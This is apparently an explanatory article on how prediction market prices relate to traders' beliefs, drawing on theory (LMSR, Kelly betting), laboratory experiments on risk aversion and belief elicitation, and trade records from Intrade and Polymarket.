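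The traders also make the market deeper than b alone would make it. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) notes that when several market makers merge, their liquidity adds up. A trader with exponential utility prices shares as an LMSR with b = 1/a would, so the market with Ana and Ben has a total liquidity of 300. Suppose a newcomer buys 30 shares when the price is resting at 0.614, then leaves. The price jumps to 0.682, then settles at 0.637 after Ana and Ben respond. An observer who looks only at the 0.682 price will overestimate the newcomer's lasting effect on the forecast.

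### A small b means a long wait

The operator can reduce the influence of the starting price by lowering b, but the price then takes longer to settle. When two traders are equally risk-averse, each trade multiplies the remaining gap in log-odds by 1/(1 + ab). With a = 0.01, this factor is 0.5 for b = 100 and 0.91 for b = 10.

| Liquidity parameter b | Resting price | Gap from 0.667 | Trades until the price stays within 0.01 of its resting point |
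|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.001 | 275 |
| 10 | 0.659 | 0.007 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.614 | 0.053 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.529 | 0.138 | 1 |

Dudík and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for traders with exponential utility. They divide the error of a market forecast into three parts. Sampling error arises because the traders have noisy information, and it shrinks as more traders join. Market-maker bias is the gap between the resting price and the price the same traders would reach without a market maker. It is roughly proportional to b when b is small. Convergence error is the gap between the current price and the resting price, and each trade reduces it more slowly when b is small.

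The latest price therefore mostly reflects the last trader's belief when b is very small, and the operator's starting price when b is very large and there are few traders.

### Traders whose wealth affects their caution

Exponential utility simplifies the algebra by leaving wealth out. In *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, Sethi and Vaughan (2015) study risk-averse traders who have limited cash and never risk all of it. Each trader has a fixed belief about one yes/no contract and returns to the market repeatedly, each time making the trade that looks best at that moment. The traders share the same public information but interpret it differently.

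Sethi and Vaughan prove that the price always converges. The main step is to show that a trader who comes back to a changed price moves it only part of the way back to where they last left it. Ana does this on her second visit, when she finds the price at 0.586 and moves it towards 0.667. The range of recent prices therefore cannot widen, and Sethi and Vaughan show that it eventually shrinks to a single point.

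The price at which trading settles can depend on who trades first. In one of their examples, two traders have $10 each and relative risk aversion of 2. One believes the probability is 0.20 and the other 0.90, and an LMSR with b = 10 opens at 0.60. The price settles at 0.59 if the pessimist goes first and at 0.58 if the optimist does. The order affects the prices each trader pays and so how much money they have left, which affects how cautious they are later.

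The final price can lie outside the range of the traders' beliefs. In another example, two traders believe the probability is 0.55 and 0.40 respectively, and the market opens at 0.64. Both sell at first, and the price falls to 0.540. The first trader then buys back some shares, and the price ends at 0.558, above both beliefs. However, the final price can't lie outside the range spanned by the traders' beliefs and the starting price.

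Anyone who ends up owning "yes" shares believes the probability is above the final price, and anyone who has sold more than they bought believes it is below. But the buyer with the most shares isn't necessarily the most optimistic, even if all the buyers began with the same amount of cash. Someone less optimistic may have bought more because they arrived when shares were cheaper.

The final price depends on the order of trades, so no formula based only on beliefs and budgets can give it exactly. Sethi and Vaughan approximate it by averaging the traders' beliefs, each weighted by the trader's budget, together with the starting price, weighted by the most the market maker can lose. They tested this in 100 simulated markets, each with five log-utility traders. The traders' beliefs ranged from 0 to 1 and their budgets from $10 to $20, and an LMSR with b = 20 opened at 0.50. The final price differed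 from the approximation by 0.9 percentage points on average. When they left the starting price out of the average, the difference was 2.3 points.

The approximation also worked reasonably well for other degrees of risk aversion, and worked best when relative risk aversion was between 1 and 2. It became more accurate with more traders, and the starting price hardly mattered.

If Ana and Ben have log utility and $100 each, the approximation gives a final price of (80 + 50 + 34.66)/269.31 = 0.611. Calculating their trades one by one gives 0.602. An observer who sees 0.602 and inverts the approximation infers a mean belief of 0.637, which is much closer to the true mean of 0.65 than the price is.

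Yu and colleagues give a closer approximation for log-utility traders and an LMSR. Their formula amounts to replacing the group with one log-utility trader who has the group's total money and budget-weighted mean belief. A single trader with $200 and a belief of 0.65 would leave the price at 0.601. Applying the same method in reverse to a price of 0.602 gives a mean belief of 0.651.

Sethi and Vaughan found that when beliefs clustered near 0 or 1, the final price was more extreme than the average belief. They suggest this might help explain why prediction markets beat simple averages of forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which twice won a forecasting competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, deliberately pushed its teams' average forecasts away from 0.50.

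However, their average includes the starting price, so a price can be more extreme than the average but less extreme than the traders' beliefs. For example, a single log-utility trader with $75 and a belief of 0.95 faces an LMSR with b = 20 that opens at 0.50. The average is 0.88 and the price settles at 0.90, below the trader's belief of 0.95.

### Power means, and when order stops mattering

Yu and colleagues find a large class of traders for whom neither initial wealth nor the order of trading changes the final price, provided everyone keeps returning. As with exponential utility, sure gains and losses don't change these traders' attitude to risk, so what they paid earlier has no effect on their later trades.

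For one family within this class, the final price is a weighted power mean of the traders' probabilities and the starting price. The mean for each outcome is the r-th root of the weighted average of these values, each raised to the power r. The means are then rescaled to add up to 1 across outcomes. With r = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As r approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the log-odds average for exponential utility.

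If Ana, Ben and the starting price have equal weights, the price is 0.592 for r = 2, 0.600 for r = 1, 0.606 for r = ½ and 0.614 for the geometric mean. An observer who assumes the wrong kind of average would be off by at most about two percentage points here. The choice of average matters more when beliefs are close to 0 or 1, because a single trader who is nearly certain can dominate a geometric mean.

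Yu and colleagues measured the effect of trading order in an example with three outcomes and two traders whose caution varies with wealth. With relative risk aversion of 0.5, reversing the order changed the final prices by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With relative risk aversion of 0.3 and traders of unequal wealth, reversing the order changed one price from 0.445 to 0.480.

The timing of news also affects the final price, for a similar reason. When the same news reached the two traders early in one run and late in another, the final prices differed because the trades made before the news had left the traders with different holdings.

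Yu and colleagues prove that as the number of traders grows, the final price approaches a fixed value regardless of the order in which they trade. The proof assumes that traders' beliefs and wealth are independent draws from the same distribution and that everyone is equally likely to trade at each step. The result doesn't guarantee this for an internal company market with a dozen traders, or for a market in which all the optimists arrive first and never return.

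### How wealth moves to accurate traders

So far each trader's weight has stayed fixed. If the same people trade in a series of markets, good forecasters gain money, which also gives them more influence over the price unless their utility is exponential. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) show in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that the weights of log-utility traders change exactly according to Bayes' rule.

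Their model has no market maker, so the price is the wealth-weighted mean belief, as on an exchange. A trader with wealth w and belief π above the price p stakes a fraction (π − p)/(1 − p) of that wealth on "yes". Afterwards the trader has

wπ/p if the answer is "yes", and w(1 − π)/(1 − p) if it is "no".

The same formulas hold for a trader who bets on "no". They are also the formulas for updating the probability of a hypothesis, with wealth in place of probability.

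Suppose Ana and Ben start with $100 each and bet on a series of similar events. Ana assigns each event a probability of 0.80, and Ben assigns each a probability of 0.50.

| Round | Price | Outcome | Ana's money afterwards | Ben's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | Yes | $123.08 | $76.92 |
| 2 | 0.685 | Yes | $143.82 | $56.18 |
| 3 | 0.716 | No | $101.19 | $98.81 |
| 4 | 0.652 | Yes | $124.20 | $75.80 |

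A statistician who starts out thinking that Ana and Ben are equally likely to have the right probability can use Bayes' rule to learn from the four results. These results had a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024 if Ana is right and 0.0625 if Ben is. The statistician therefore now sees a 0.1024/(0.1024 + 0.0625) = 62.1% probability that Ana is right, which equals her share of the money. The statistician's forecast also equals the next price, 0.686, although neither trader has changed their mind.

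It follows that the market can't do much worse than its best trader. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, which is the sum over all rounds of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. They prove that the market's log loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. This is because a trader's share after any number of rounds is w × e^(market's loss − trader's loss), and no share can exceed 1. Over the four rounds the market's loss is 2.50 and Ana's is 2.28, so the difference is 0.22, below the limit of ln 2 = 0.69. The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and it holds for every possible sequence of outcomes.

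The guarantee is about how the market compares with its traders, not with the truth. If the events happen 70% of the time, Ana forecasts better than Ben, so she ends up with nearly all the money and the price approaches 0.80. The price is closer to 0.70 early on, when both still have money.

This problem disappears when traders hold a wide range of beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders whose estimates of an event's probability were spread between 0 and 1, and the price followed the event's observed frequency very closely. After the event had occurred in ten of fifteen rounds, the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two thirds.

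Many real bettors stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a bettor with belief π who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount at price p makes the same bet as someone who stakes the full Kelly amount with belief λπ + (1 − λ)p. At a price of 0.50, someone who believes 0.80 and stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount makes the same bet as someone who believes 0.56 and stakes the full amount. An observer who sees only this bet cannot tell whether it came from a very cautious person who ignores the price or from a full Kelly bettor who started at 0.80 and then gave the price four fifths of the weight.

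In a simulation where all 100 traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, money moved to the accurate traders more slowly. The price stayed volatile and depended more on recent events than on old ones.

*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea before the outcome is known. It values each bettor's open bets at the current price and treats the resulting wealth as the credibility of that bettor's forecasting model. In its example, two models that start with equal credibility move to 45% and 55%. These changes reflect other bettors' opinions rather than the outcome, so a good model can lose credibility merely because it disagrees with the crowd.

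### What a badly informed trader can do

Traders in an LMSR win money from the operator and lose money to it, so the exact match with Bayes' rule no longer holds. Abernethy and colleagues instead limit the harm one trader can do over a series of markets.

Since an LMSR trade that moves the price of the eventual outcome from p to p′ earns b ln(p′/p), a trader who makes the forecast worse pays b dollars for each unit by which its log loss rises. Nobody can lose more than they have, so over any number of markets, a trader who brings in no new money can raise the total log loss by at most their starting budget divided by b. (Abernethy and colleagues set b = 1, which makes the limit equal to the budget itself.)

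For example, someone with $30 can raise the log loss by at most 0.30 when b = 100. If they push the price from 0.50 to 0.630 and the answer is "no", the log loss rises from 0.69 to 0.99, and they have no money left for the next market.

A limit on log loss still allows large changes in the price. The same $30 could raise a price of 0.05 to 0.296, which would badly mislead anyone who consulted the market at that moment. The limit also covers only the trader's own change to the forecast, not mistakes later traders make by learning from it. It applies per dollar, so ten accounts with $30 each can do ten times as much damage.

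Abernethy and colleagues also show that a trader who has money left and disagrees with the price always expects a profit. Under their simplified rule for limited budgets, a trader who buys a given fraction of the shares needed to move the price to their belief expects at least that fraction of the profit they would expect with an unlimited budget. For a trader with $30 and a belief of 0.80, this guarantees an expected profit of at least $6.31, and the actual expected profit is $11.06. They suggest that informed traders will eventually have enough money to move the price to their beliefs.

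However, the trader's expected profit is based on their own beliefs, which may be badly informed. If the true probability were 0.50, this purchase would lose $2.55 on average. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that the result extends to true probabilities only if traders form their beliefs optimally.

A positive expected profit doesn't guarantee that a trader's wealth will grow, even if the trader's beliefs are correct. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60, and a trader who knows this spends their entire $22.31 to move the price to 0.60. The purchase earns $2.01 on average, but the trader has a 40% chance of losing everything and being unable to correct any later price. A log-utility trader with the same belief would buy fewer shares and always have some money left for the next market.

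## Laboratory experiments on risk, belief and trading

In a laboratory, a researcher can tell someone that an event has a probability of 0.80 and then see what that person reports or buys. If the report or purchase implies a different probability, the difference must come from how the person responds to the task, because the researcher supplied the belief. Such experiments confirm that risk-averse people trade less. Participants also act on only part of what they know, and risk aversion, limited budgets and learning from prices don't seem to explain why.

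### Correcting reports for attitudes to risk

An LMSR trade is equivalent to a report under a scoring rule, so experiments that pay single forecasters are also evidence about traders. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians*, asked people for 100 probability judgments on matters such as past share prices in Amsterdam, and for another 20 to measure how each person distorted their answers. In one version, they paid for only one judgment, chosen at random.

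Suppose someone knows that an event has a probability of 0.80 but reports 0.72, which is the best report under the quadratic score for the earlier forecaster with a = 0.01. The researcher assumes that this person would also report 0.72 for a share price movement they thought 80% likely, and so interprets that report as a belief of 0.80. The researcher repeats this at many known probabilities to get a correction curve for each person, using the same scoring rule for everyone.

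This method needs no formula for utility, so it avoids the problem that Andersen, Fountain and colleagues found, where the same answers implied different beliefs under two theories of choice. But it requires asking each person many questions, and it assumes that people treat uncertainty about a share price the same way they treat a known probability.

The correction also fails where several beliefs lead to the same report. According to *Lossed in translation*, people paid by the quadratic score report exactly 0.50 more often than expected utility theory can explain. Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains even when both are tiny, could produce this. A report of 0.50 pays the same whatever happens, and any other report risks a lower payment. If losses count double, a person moves away from 0.50 only when they think one outcome is more than twice as likely as the other. Every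 belief between 0.333 and 0.667 then produces a report of 0.50.

Loss aversion would affect LMSR traders in the same way, with the current price in place of 0.50. If losses count double and the price is 0.50, someone who believes 0.65 doesn't trade. Someone who believes 0.80 stops buying at 0.667, the same price at which the trader with a = 0.01 stops when b = 100. Lowering b moves that trader's stopping price closer to 0.80 but doesn't change the loss-averse trader's, because losses count double whatever their size.

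An earlier experiment, in Sonnemans and Offerman's *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (2001), had more encouraging results, with people mostly reporting truthfully under the quadratic score. But people who received a flat fee also gave good judgments, so a truthful report doesn't prove that the scoring rule made the person truthful.

### Paying in chances of a prize

In theory, rewarding forecasters with chances of a prize keeps their attitude to risk from affecting their reports. Hossain and Okui (2013) tested this method against the quadratic score in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. According to Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, each participant reported the chances of yes/no events under both rules, and the researchers knew the true probabilities. Reports were closer to the true probabilities when the reward was a chance of a prize than under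 the quadratic score.

A method can outperform the quadratic score and still produce many false reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) measured how many in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students in Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight chances in ten, and then asked them for that probability with the answer on the screen. The quadratic score determined each student's chance of winning $8.

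All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned about the payments.

| What participants learned | False reports when the probability was 0.50 | False reports when it was 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 or 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each report | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 21.6% | 39.8% |
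| No numbers | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| No numbers, then their own chances after each round: first two rounds | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| The same group: last two rounds | 25.5% | 40.6% |

Explaining the payments in detail made participants less truthful. In the first group, 85% of participants gave at least one false report, and false reports missed the true probability by 17 percentage points on average. When the true probability was not 50%, more than half of the false reports lay between it and 50%. One participant explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize regardless of the urn.

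Such caution cost participants very little. With an $8 prize, reporting 0.70 instead of 0.80 cost eight cents on average, and only two of each person's thirty reports counted for payment. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would behave if a false report cost them more.

For probabilities other than 0.50, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38% of the first group's false reports to confusion or other features of the task, because false reports remained at that level when people saw no numbers, and the other 62% to the payments. The calculator, which averaged the chances over the two urns, removed about a quarter of the false reports, although the reduction was of borderline statistical significance. Failing to combine the two stages of the lottery is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since measured attitudes to risk did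 not predict who misreported or in which direction.

In another treatment, participants chose between the same pairs of lotteries without any mention of beliefs. Most still failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and they tended towards pairs that offered similar chances for both urns. Many people apparently either prefer such a hedge or can't see that it lowers their overall chance of winning.

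Danz and colleagues argue that the group who learned about the payments from their own results also shows a bias towards 0.50. Their figures support this only partly. For probabilities other than 0.50, false reports doubled between the first and last rounds as the group learned. But in the last two rounds, 27.5% of reports were too extreme and only 8.7% lay between the true probability and 0.50.

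The bias can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimated their rank in a group of four. Men were more confident than women when nobody saw the numbers behind the payments, as in the original experiment, but the difference disappeared when participants saw them.

The most truthful participants had to trust that honesty paid. A prediction market can't work this way, because traders need to see prices before they buy. If traders hedge as these students did, they will leave the price too close to where it started, because not trading is the choice that pays the same whatever happens.

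### Hedging with another bet

Someone with another stake in the event has a further reason to misreport, because the payment can serve as insurance. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people hedge this way, using a design that in theory removes the opportunity to do so.

The study concluded that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity to hedge is very prominent. When the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong, many participants hedged. Some also changed their decisions because they expected others to hedge, so a stake can affect the choices even of people who don't hedge.

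This gives some support to Hanson's view that simple scoring rules can work without correction for outside stakes. But it gives little reason to expect the same when a company asks employees to trade on their own project, because an employee who will receive a $200 bonus if the product ships on time is very likely to notice the connection between the bonus and the market.

### Markets sorted by risk aversion

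In *Risk aversion in prediction markets*, Boulu-Reshef, Comeig and colleagues (2016) studied how traders' attitudes to risk affected markets on the two semifinals of the 2015 American men's college basketball championship. They reported a significant price difference. Nobody knows what probability a well-informed trader should have assigned to each team winning a real game, so it is hard to say how far risk aversion moved prices away from correct beliefs.

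In *Risk aversion and information aggregation in binary-asset markets*, Filippin and Mantovani (2023) controlled the evidence that traders received. In each round, a computer picked one of four urns, which held 47, 49, 51 and 53 blue marbles out of 100. A contract paid 100 units, worth €1, if most of the marbles in the chosen urn were blue. Each of the eleven traders in a market received a different clue about the number of blue marbles, off by at most five.

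Traders whose clue was between 42 and 45 could work out that blue was in the minority, and those whose clue was 55 or more that it was in the majority. Clues from 48 to 52 were uninformative. The rest implied a probability of one third or two thirds that blue was in the majority. At least two traders in every market therefore knew for certain whether the contract would pay.

The 220 traders each played twelve rounds, with 1,000 units to spend per round. They submitted orders without seeing anyone else's, and the computer then found the one price at which purchases equalled sales (a call auction).

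Before trading, participants decided how much of 200 units to put into a gamble that returned either 2.5 times the stake or nothing, with equal chances. A risk-neutral person would have staked all 200. Only 10% did, and the median stake was 100. Filippin and Mantovani put the more cautious half of each session in one market and the less cautious half in another.

The 200 units were worth only €2. A person with log utility and €1,000 of wealth would have staked all of it, so these choices suggest that people don't weigh a small gamble against their total wealth. It is also risky to apply a risk-aversion coefficient measured at such small stakes to larger sums. With exponential utility, staking half of the €2 implies a coefficient of about 0.16 per euro, and someone with that coefficient would pay €96 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses €100.

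The table compares the prices in the experiment with those predicted for traders who rely only on their own clues. The price would equal the mean of their correct beliefs if they had log utility, and would follow Manski's rule if they were risk-neutral. With 47 blue marbles, five of the eleven traders hold a belief of 50% and the others hold lower ones, so the price under Manski's rule is 5/11 of 100 units.

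| Blue marbles | Traders who know the answer | Mean of correct beliefs | Price with risk-neutral traders | Average price in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 4 | 28.8 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
| 49 | 2 | 40.9 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| 51 | 2 | 59.1 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| 53 | 4 | 71.2 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

Individual traders behaved roughly as the theory of risk aversion predicts. The least cautious quarter of participants wanted to trade 27% more contracts, on average, than the most cautious quarter. But risk aversion did not have the predicted effect on prices. Relative risk aversion averaged 0.23 in the markets with bolder traders and 1.19 in the markets with more cautious traders. Given this difference, prices in the second group should have been about 13 units further from 50 for the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles, and about 7 units further for the other two. Filippin and Mantovani found no significant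 difference for three of the urns. For the fourth, the price was closer to 50 in the markets with more cautious traders, the opposite of the prediction.

The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 13 units, but it could more easily have missed a gap of 7.

### Trading on less than one believes

The traders weren't risk-neutral, even though the average prices were consistent with risk-neutral trading. Risk-neutral traders would have staked all their money whenever the price differed from their belief, but these traders committed only 53% of theirs.

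Filippin and Mantovani explain the prices by looking at the price at which each trader switched from buying to selling. In theory, a trader who holds no shares and has no outside stake switches at the price that matches their belief, whatever their attitude to risk. Risk aversion changes how much they trade above and below that price. Yet people whose clue implied a probability of 0.667 switched at about 55 units, so they offered to sell contracts for less than the payout they should have expected.

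Misunderstood clues don't explain this. Before each round of trading, participants reported their beliefs and could win a prize for accuracy, under the same kind of rule that Danz and colleagues tested. Participants whose clue implied a probability of 0.667 reported 0.756 on average, which is further from 0.50 than the correct answer.

A shortage of money doesn't explain it either, since traders left almost half of theirs unused. To check whether traders were allowing for what others might know, Filippin and Mantovani gave 38 more participants random prices, which could carry no information about the urn. These participants' orders did not differ significantly from those in the real auctions. The test could have missed a modest difference with so few people, but it gives no sign that learning from the price was responsible.

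Filippin and Mantovani call this behaviour operational conservatism. They model it by replacing the trader's belief with

(1 − d) × belief + d × 0.50,

where d is the share of the information that the trader fails to use. They estimate d separately for each person, along with risk aversion. Its average is 0.64, and it is significantly above zero for 141 of the 219 people they could assess. For a market of log-utility traders, a d of 0.64 would give prices of 42.4, 46.7, 53.3 and 57.6, all within four units of the averages in the table.

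An observer of the LMSR in the shared example would badly misjudge such a trader's belief. With d = 0.64, someone who believes 0.80 acts on a belief of 0.608. If risk-neutral, they buy 43.9 shares instead of 138.6 and expect to earn $10.78 instead of $19.27. A smaller b wouldn't help, because the trader would still stop buying when the price reached 0.608.

It is less clear what would happen at another starting price. Traders in the experiment may have been drawn to 0.50 because it was the probability before anyone received a clue, because it was the middle of the scale, or because it was close to the usual price. If they were drawn to the current price, an LMSR trader who finds the price at 0.90 will stay too close to 0.90.

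Practice reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the model allowed d to change over time, d fell from about 0.73 in the first round to 0.54 in the last three. People with a higher d also had lower potential earnings. Since ignoring information was costly, indifference between nearly equal choices is a less convincing explanation here than it is for the false reports in Pittsburgh.

Operational conservatism may also explain why the cautious and bold markets had similar prices. Higher risk aversion should move the price away from 50, but the cautious markets also used less of their information (a median d of 0.70, against 0.58 in the bold markets), which moves the price back towards it. The difference in d fell just short of conventional statistical significance, so this explanation is tentative.

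The experiment also casts doubt on using a prior measure of someone's risk aversion to interpret their trades. Median relative risk aversion was 0.32 when estimated from the gamble and 1.86 when estimated from the same people's orders. People who were more cautious in the gamble tended to be more cautious in the market, but the correlation was only 0.16.

### What traders learn in an open market

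Participants in a call auction see no price until trading is over. Mantovani and Filippin (2026), in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, compared the call auctions with double auctions, in which traders can see each other's orders and trade for three minutes. They used the same urns and clues, and split their 440 participants equally between the two auction types.

The researchers expected the call auction price to be closer to the mean belief than the double auction price. Call auction traders can learn from a price only by imagining it and asking what others must know if the price turns out to be, for example, 40. Earlier experiments suggest that people rarely manage this. Double auction traders can learn from actual offers, which should move the price past the mean belief and towards the true value of 0 or 100.

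Prices ended near the mean belief in the double auction instead. They started close to the call auction's prices and moved away from 50 as trading went on. By the last ten trades, they did not differ significantly from the mean belief for any urn. They were closer to the mean belief than to the contract's true value in 90% of rounds.

Even the double auction combined the traders' information poorly. At least two of the eleven traders always knew the answer, but the price ended on the wrong side of 50 in 22% of rounds, compared with 16% in the call auction, a difference that was not significant. Filippin and Mantovani cite Page and Siemroth's large analysis of experiments with similar contracts, which also found that prices absorb little private information even in double auctions.

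Mantovani and Filippin asked for beliefs again after trading. The table gives the average reported probability that the contract would pay.

| Correct belief given the clue | Double auction, before trading | Double auction, after trading | Call auction, before trading | Call auction, after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 13.5% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| 33.3% | 28.3% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 31.1% |
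| 50% | 51.4% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 49.4% |
| 66.7% | 76.3% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 61.4% |
| 100% | 97.6% | 90.3% | 97.1% | 83.8% |

People whose clue settled the question became less sure of the answer after seeing the market. In the call auction, traders who knew that a contract was worthless moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the average price, even though they had nothing to learn from it. They treated the price as one more estimate to average with their own. Averaging is suitable for evidence about a rate, but not for clues about a settled fact. On average, participants' beliefs were less accurate after trading than before in both kinds of auction.

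The way the researchers paid for beliefs probably did not cause these changes. Participants reported under the same rule both times, and those with decisive clues reported near certainty the first time. The researchers also based the payments for beliefs and trading on different rounds, so participants could not use their reports to hedge their contracts.

Oddly, prices in the double auction became more accurate while beliefs became less accurate. Mantovani and Filippin suggest that traders began by using only part of their information and used more of it as they competed with each other. A trader who puts the probability at 0.04 might at first bid as if it were 0.25. By the end, the trader's belief might have drifted to 0.13, but a bid that fully reflected that belief would still be closer to the truth than the first bid. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because a double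 auction makes it hard to reconstruct what each person would have bought at every price.

Risk aversion again had no detectable effect on prices. Given the participants' choices in the gamble, prices in the cautious and bold markets should have differed by about 15 units for the two most informative urns and 9 units for the others. In the double auction, the average difference in the predicted direction was never more than 3.9 units. The call auction results overlap with those in the 2023 paper, so only the double auctions are new evidence on this point.

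Traders exchanged fewer contracts than the risk aversion measured by the gamble would predict. In the markets with less risk-averse traders, for example, they should have exchanged about 85 contracts when the urn held 47 blue marbles, but they exchanged 46 in the double auction and 34 in the call auction. Every trader had the same 1,000 units, so the experiment doesn't show how richer or poorer traders would have behaved.

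Traders' beliefs drift towards the price, so asking them what they think after a market closes is a poor way to find out what they believed when they traded. Their disagreement, measured by the variance of their beliefs, fell by between a fifth and a quarter during trading.

Mantovani and Filippin propose supplementing double auctions with direct questions about beliefs or with a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), partly to avoid making traders less well informed. Asking people for their beliefs before they see a price would achieve this. An LMSR might not, because it shows a price from the start and traders could drift towards it, as they did in the auctions.

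## Records of real markets

Outside the laboratory, an exchange records what people buy but not what they believe, and nobody knows the correct probability of an election result. So researchers have instead compared prices with the beliefs of people in polls and contests, followed the same accounts from trade to trade, and counted how often contracts at a given price pay off.

### Stated beliefs beside prices

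On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a Tradesports contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents. In polls from the last weeks of the campaign, about 62% of respondents thought Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz combine the two figures to estimate what traders believed, assuming that traders' beliefs resembled the public's.

Under Manski's rule for risk-neutral traders with limited money, a price of 0.55 means that 55% of traders put Bush's chance above 0.55. The polls put 62% of people above 0.50, so the other 7% must have been in between. Wolfers and Zitzewitz then assume a shape for the whole distribution of beliefs and find the version that fits both figures. The table shows the mean belief for three shapes. (The beta distribution is a flexible curve between 0 and 1.)

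| Relative risk aversion | Normal | Beta | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Manski's traders) | 0.578 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
| ⅓ | 0.560 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 1 (log utility) | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.546 | 0.547 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.548 |

Every mean is within four percentage points of the price, but this depends heavily on the assumed shapes. If we know only that 55% of traders were above 0.55, 7% were between 0.50 and 0.55, and the rest were below 0.50, the mean could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.78. The poll therefore barely narrows Manski's limits of 0.30 and 0.80. With the normal curve, the estimated standard deviation of beliefs also differs, at 0.28 for Manski's traders and 0.16 for traders with log utility.

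Wolfers and Zitzewitz also use two datasets in which people stated probabilities directly. The first is from Probability Football, a free contest in which players estimated each team's chance of winning every NFL game. The data cover the four seasons from 2000 to 2003, with about 1,320 players per game and 1.4 million estimates in all. The contest used a quadratic score, and players were told that honest estimates would earn the most points on average.

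Only the top three players won cash, which could have tempted people to gamble on extreme forecasts. About 40% of players reported 0 or 1 for at least a tenth of their games. This was a poor strategy, as these players made up only 5% of those who finished in the top twentieth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped all of these players' estimates.

The remaining players' mean estimates were close to the prices of real-money contracts on the same games. Where the two differed, the price was further from 0.50. Risk-averse traders produce this pattern, and a relative risk aversion of 5 fitted best. But the contestants and the traders were not necessarily the same people, and the traders may have been better informed, which would also have moved prices further from 0.50. In the 2003 contest, two mock entries that copied market prices came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

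The second set comes from the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which asked people for the probability that a $1,000 investment in a diversified share fund would gain at least 10% over the next year. The average answer was 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. No contract paid out on exactly this event, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz used the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index to estimate what one would have cost. A relative risk aversion of 1 or 2 best reconciled the survey answers with these prices.

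This comparison is also difficult because most investors are richer when shares rise, which gives them an outside stake in the event. A calculation that leaves out this stake will misjudge their risk aversion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that neither dataset is a robust way to measure risk aversion. They conclude only that moderate risk aversion fits the data and that Manski's model does not.

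### Following individual accounts

Acker's *Prediction Markets: Reality and Theory* (2016) uses records of individual trades in markets on the 2008 and 2012 American presidential elections. The traders' behavior varied enormously, whereas traders in standard models differ only in beliefs and wealth.

Acker then simulates markets whose traders have different motives and tastes for risk. The simulations reproduce the herding, persistent betting against the crowd, very unequal profits and favourite-longshot bias seen in the real markets. Risk-seeking traders distort prices especially strongly, even when beliefs are spread symmetrically around the truth. A taste for risk could therefore explain these features, but other mixtures of traders might produce them too.

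A risk-seeker's purchase may reveal little about their belief. Suppose a trader values wealth w as w^1.5 and faces a "yes" contract at 5 cents. If they stake everything and win, their wealth is multiplied by 20 on "yes" but by only 1.05 on "no". This trader prefers "yes" whenever they believe its probability is above about 1.2%, whereas a risk-neutral trader would buy at that price only if they believed it was above 5%.

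*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2016) studied the 2012 presidential market on the now-closed exchange Intrade. It found that most traders who bet on a direction consistently chose the same one. In many models, informed traders buy when the price is below their estimate and sell when it is above. Someone who only buys may have an estimate that stays above the price, but may also want insurance or enjoy backing a favourite candidate.

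Rothschild and Sethi also found evidence suggesting that a single large trader manipulated the price. If so, the trader placed orders to create the price they wanted other people to see, and an observer who applied the simple rule would have mistaken those orders for evidence of the trader's belief.

Polymarket's public records cover far more people. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) study 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* Among users who made a profit, the top 1% collected 76.5% of all gains. In an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the researchers said that about 40% of users made a profit and that the top 0.1% of traders account for roughly half of all gains.

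Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. A large profit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a trader forecasts events well, because traders who post offers can also earn the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders who did well in one month were only modestly more likely to do well in the next, and Akey and colleagues warn that even this may come from how the sample was selected rather than from skill. They also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

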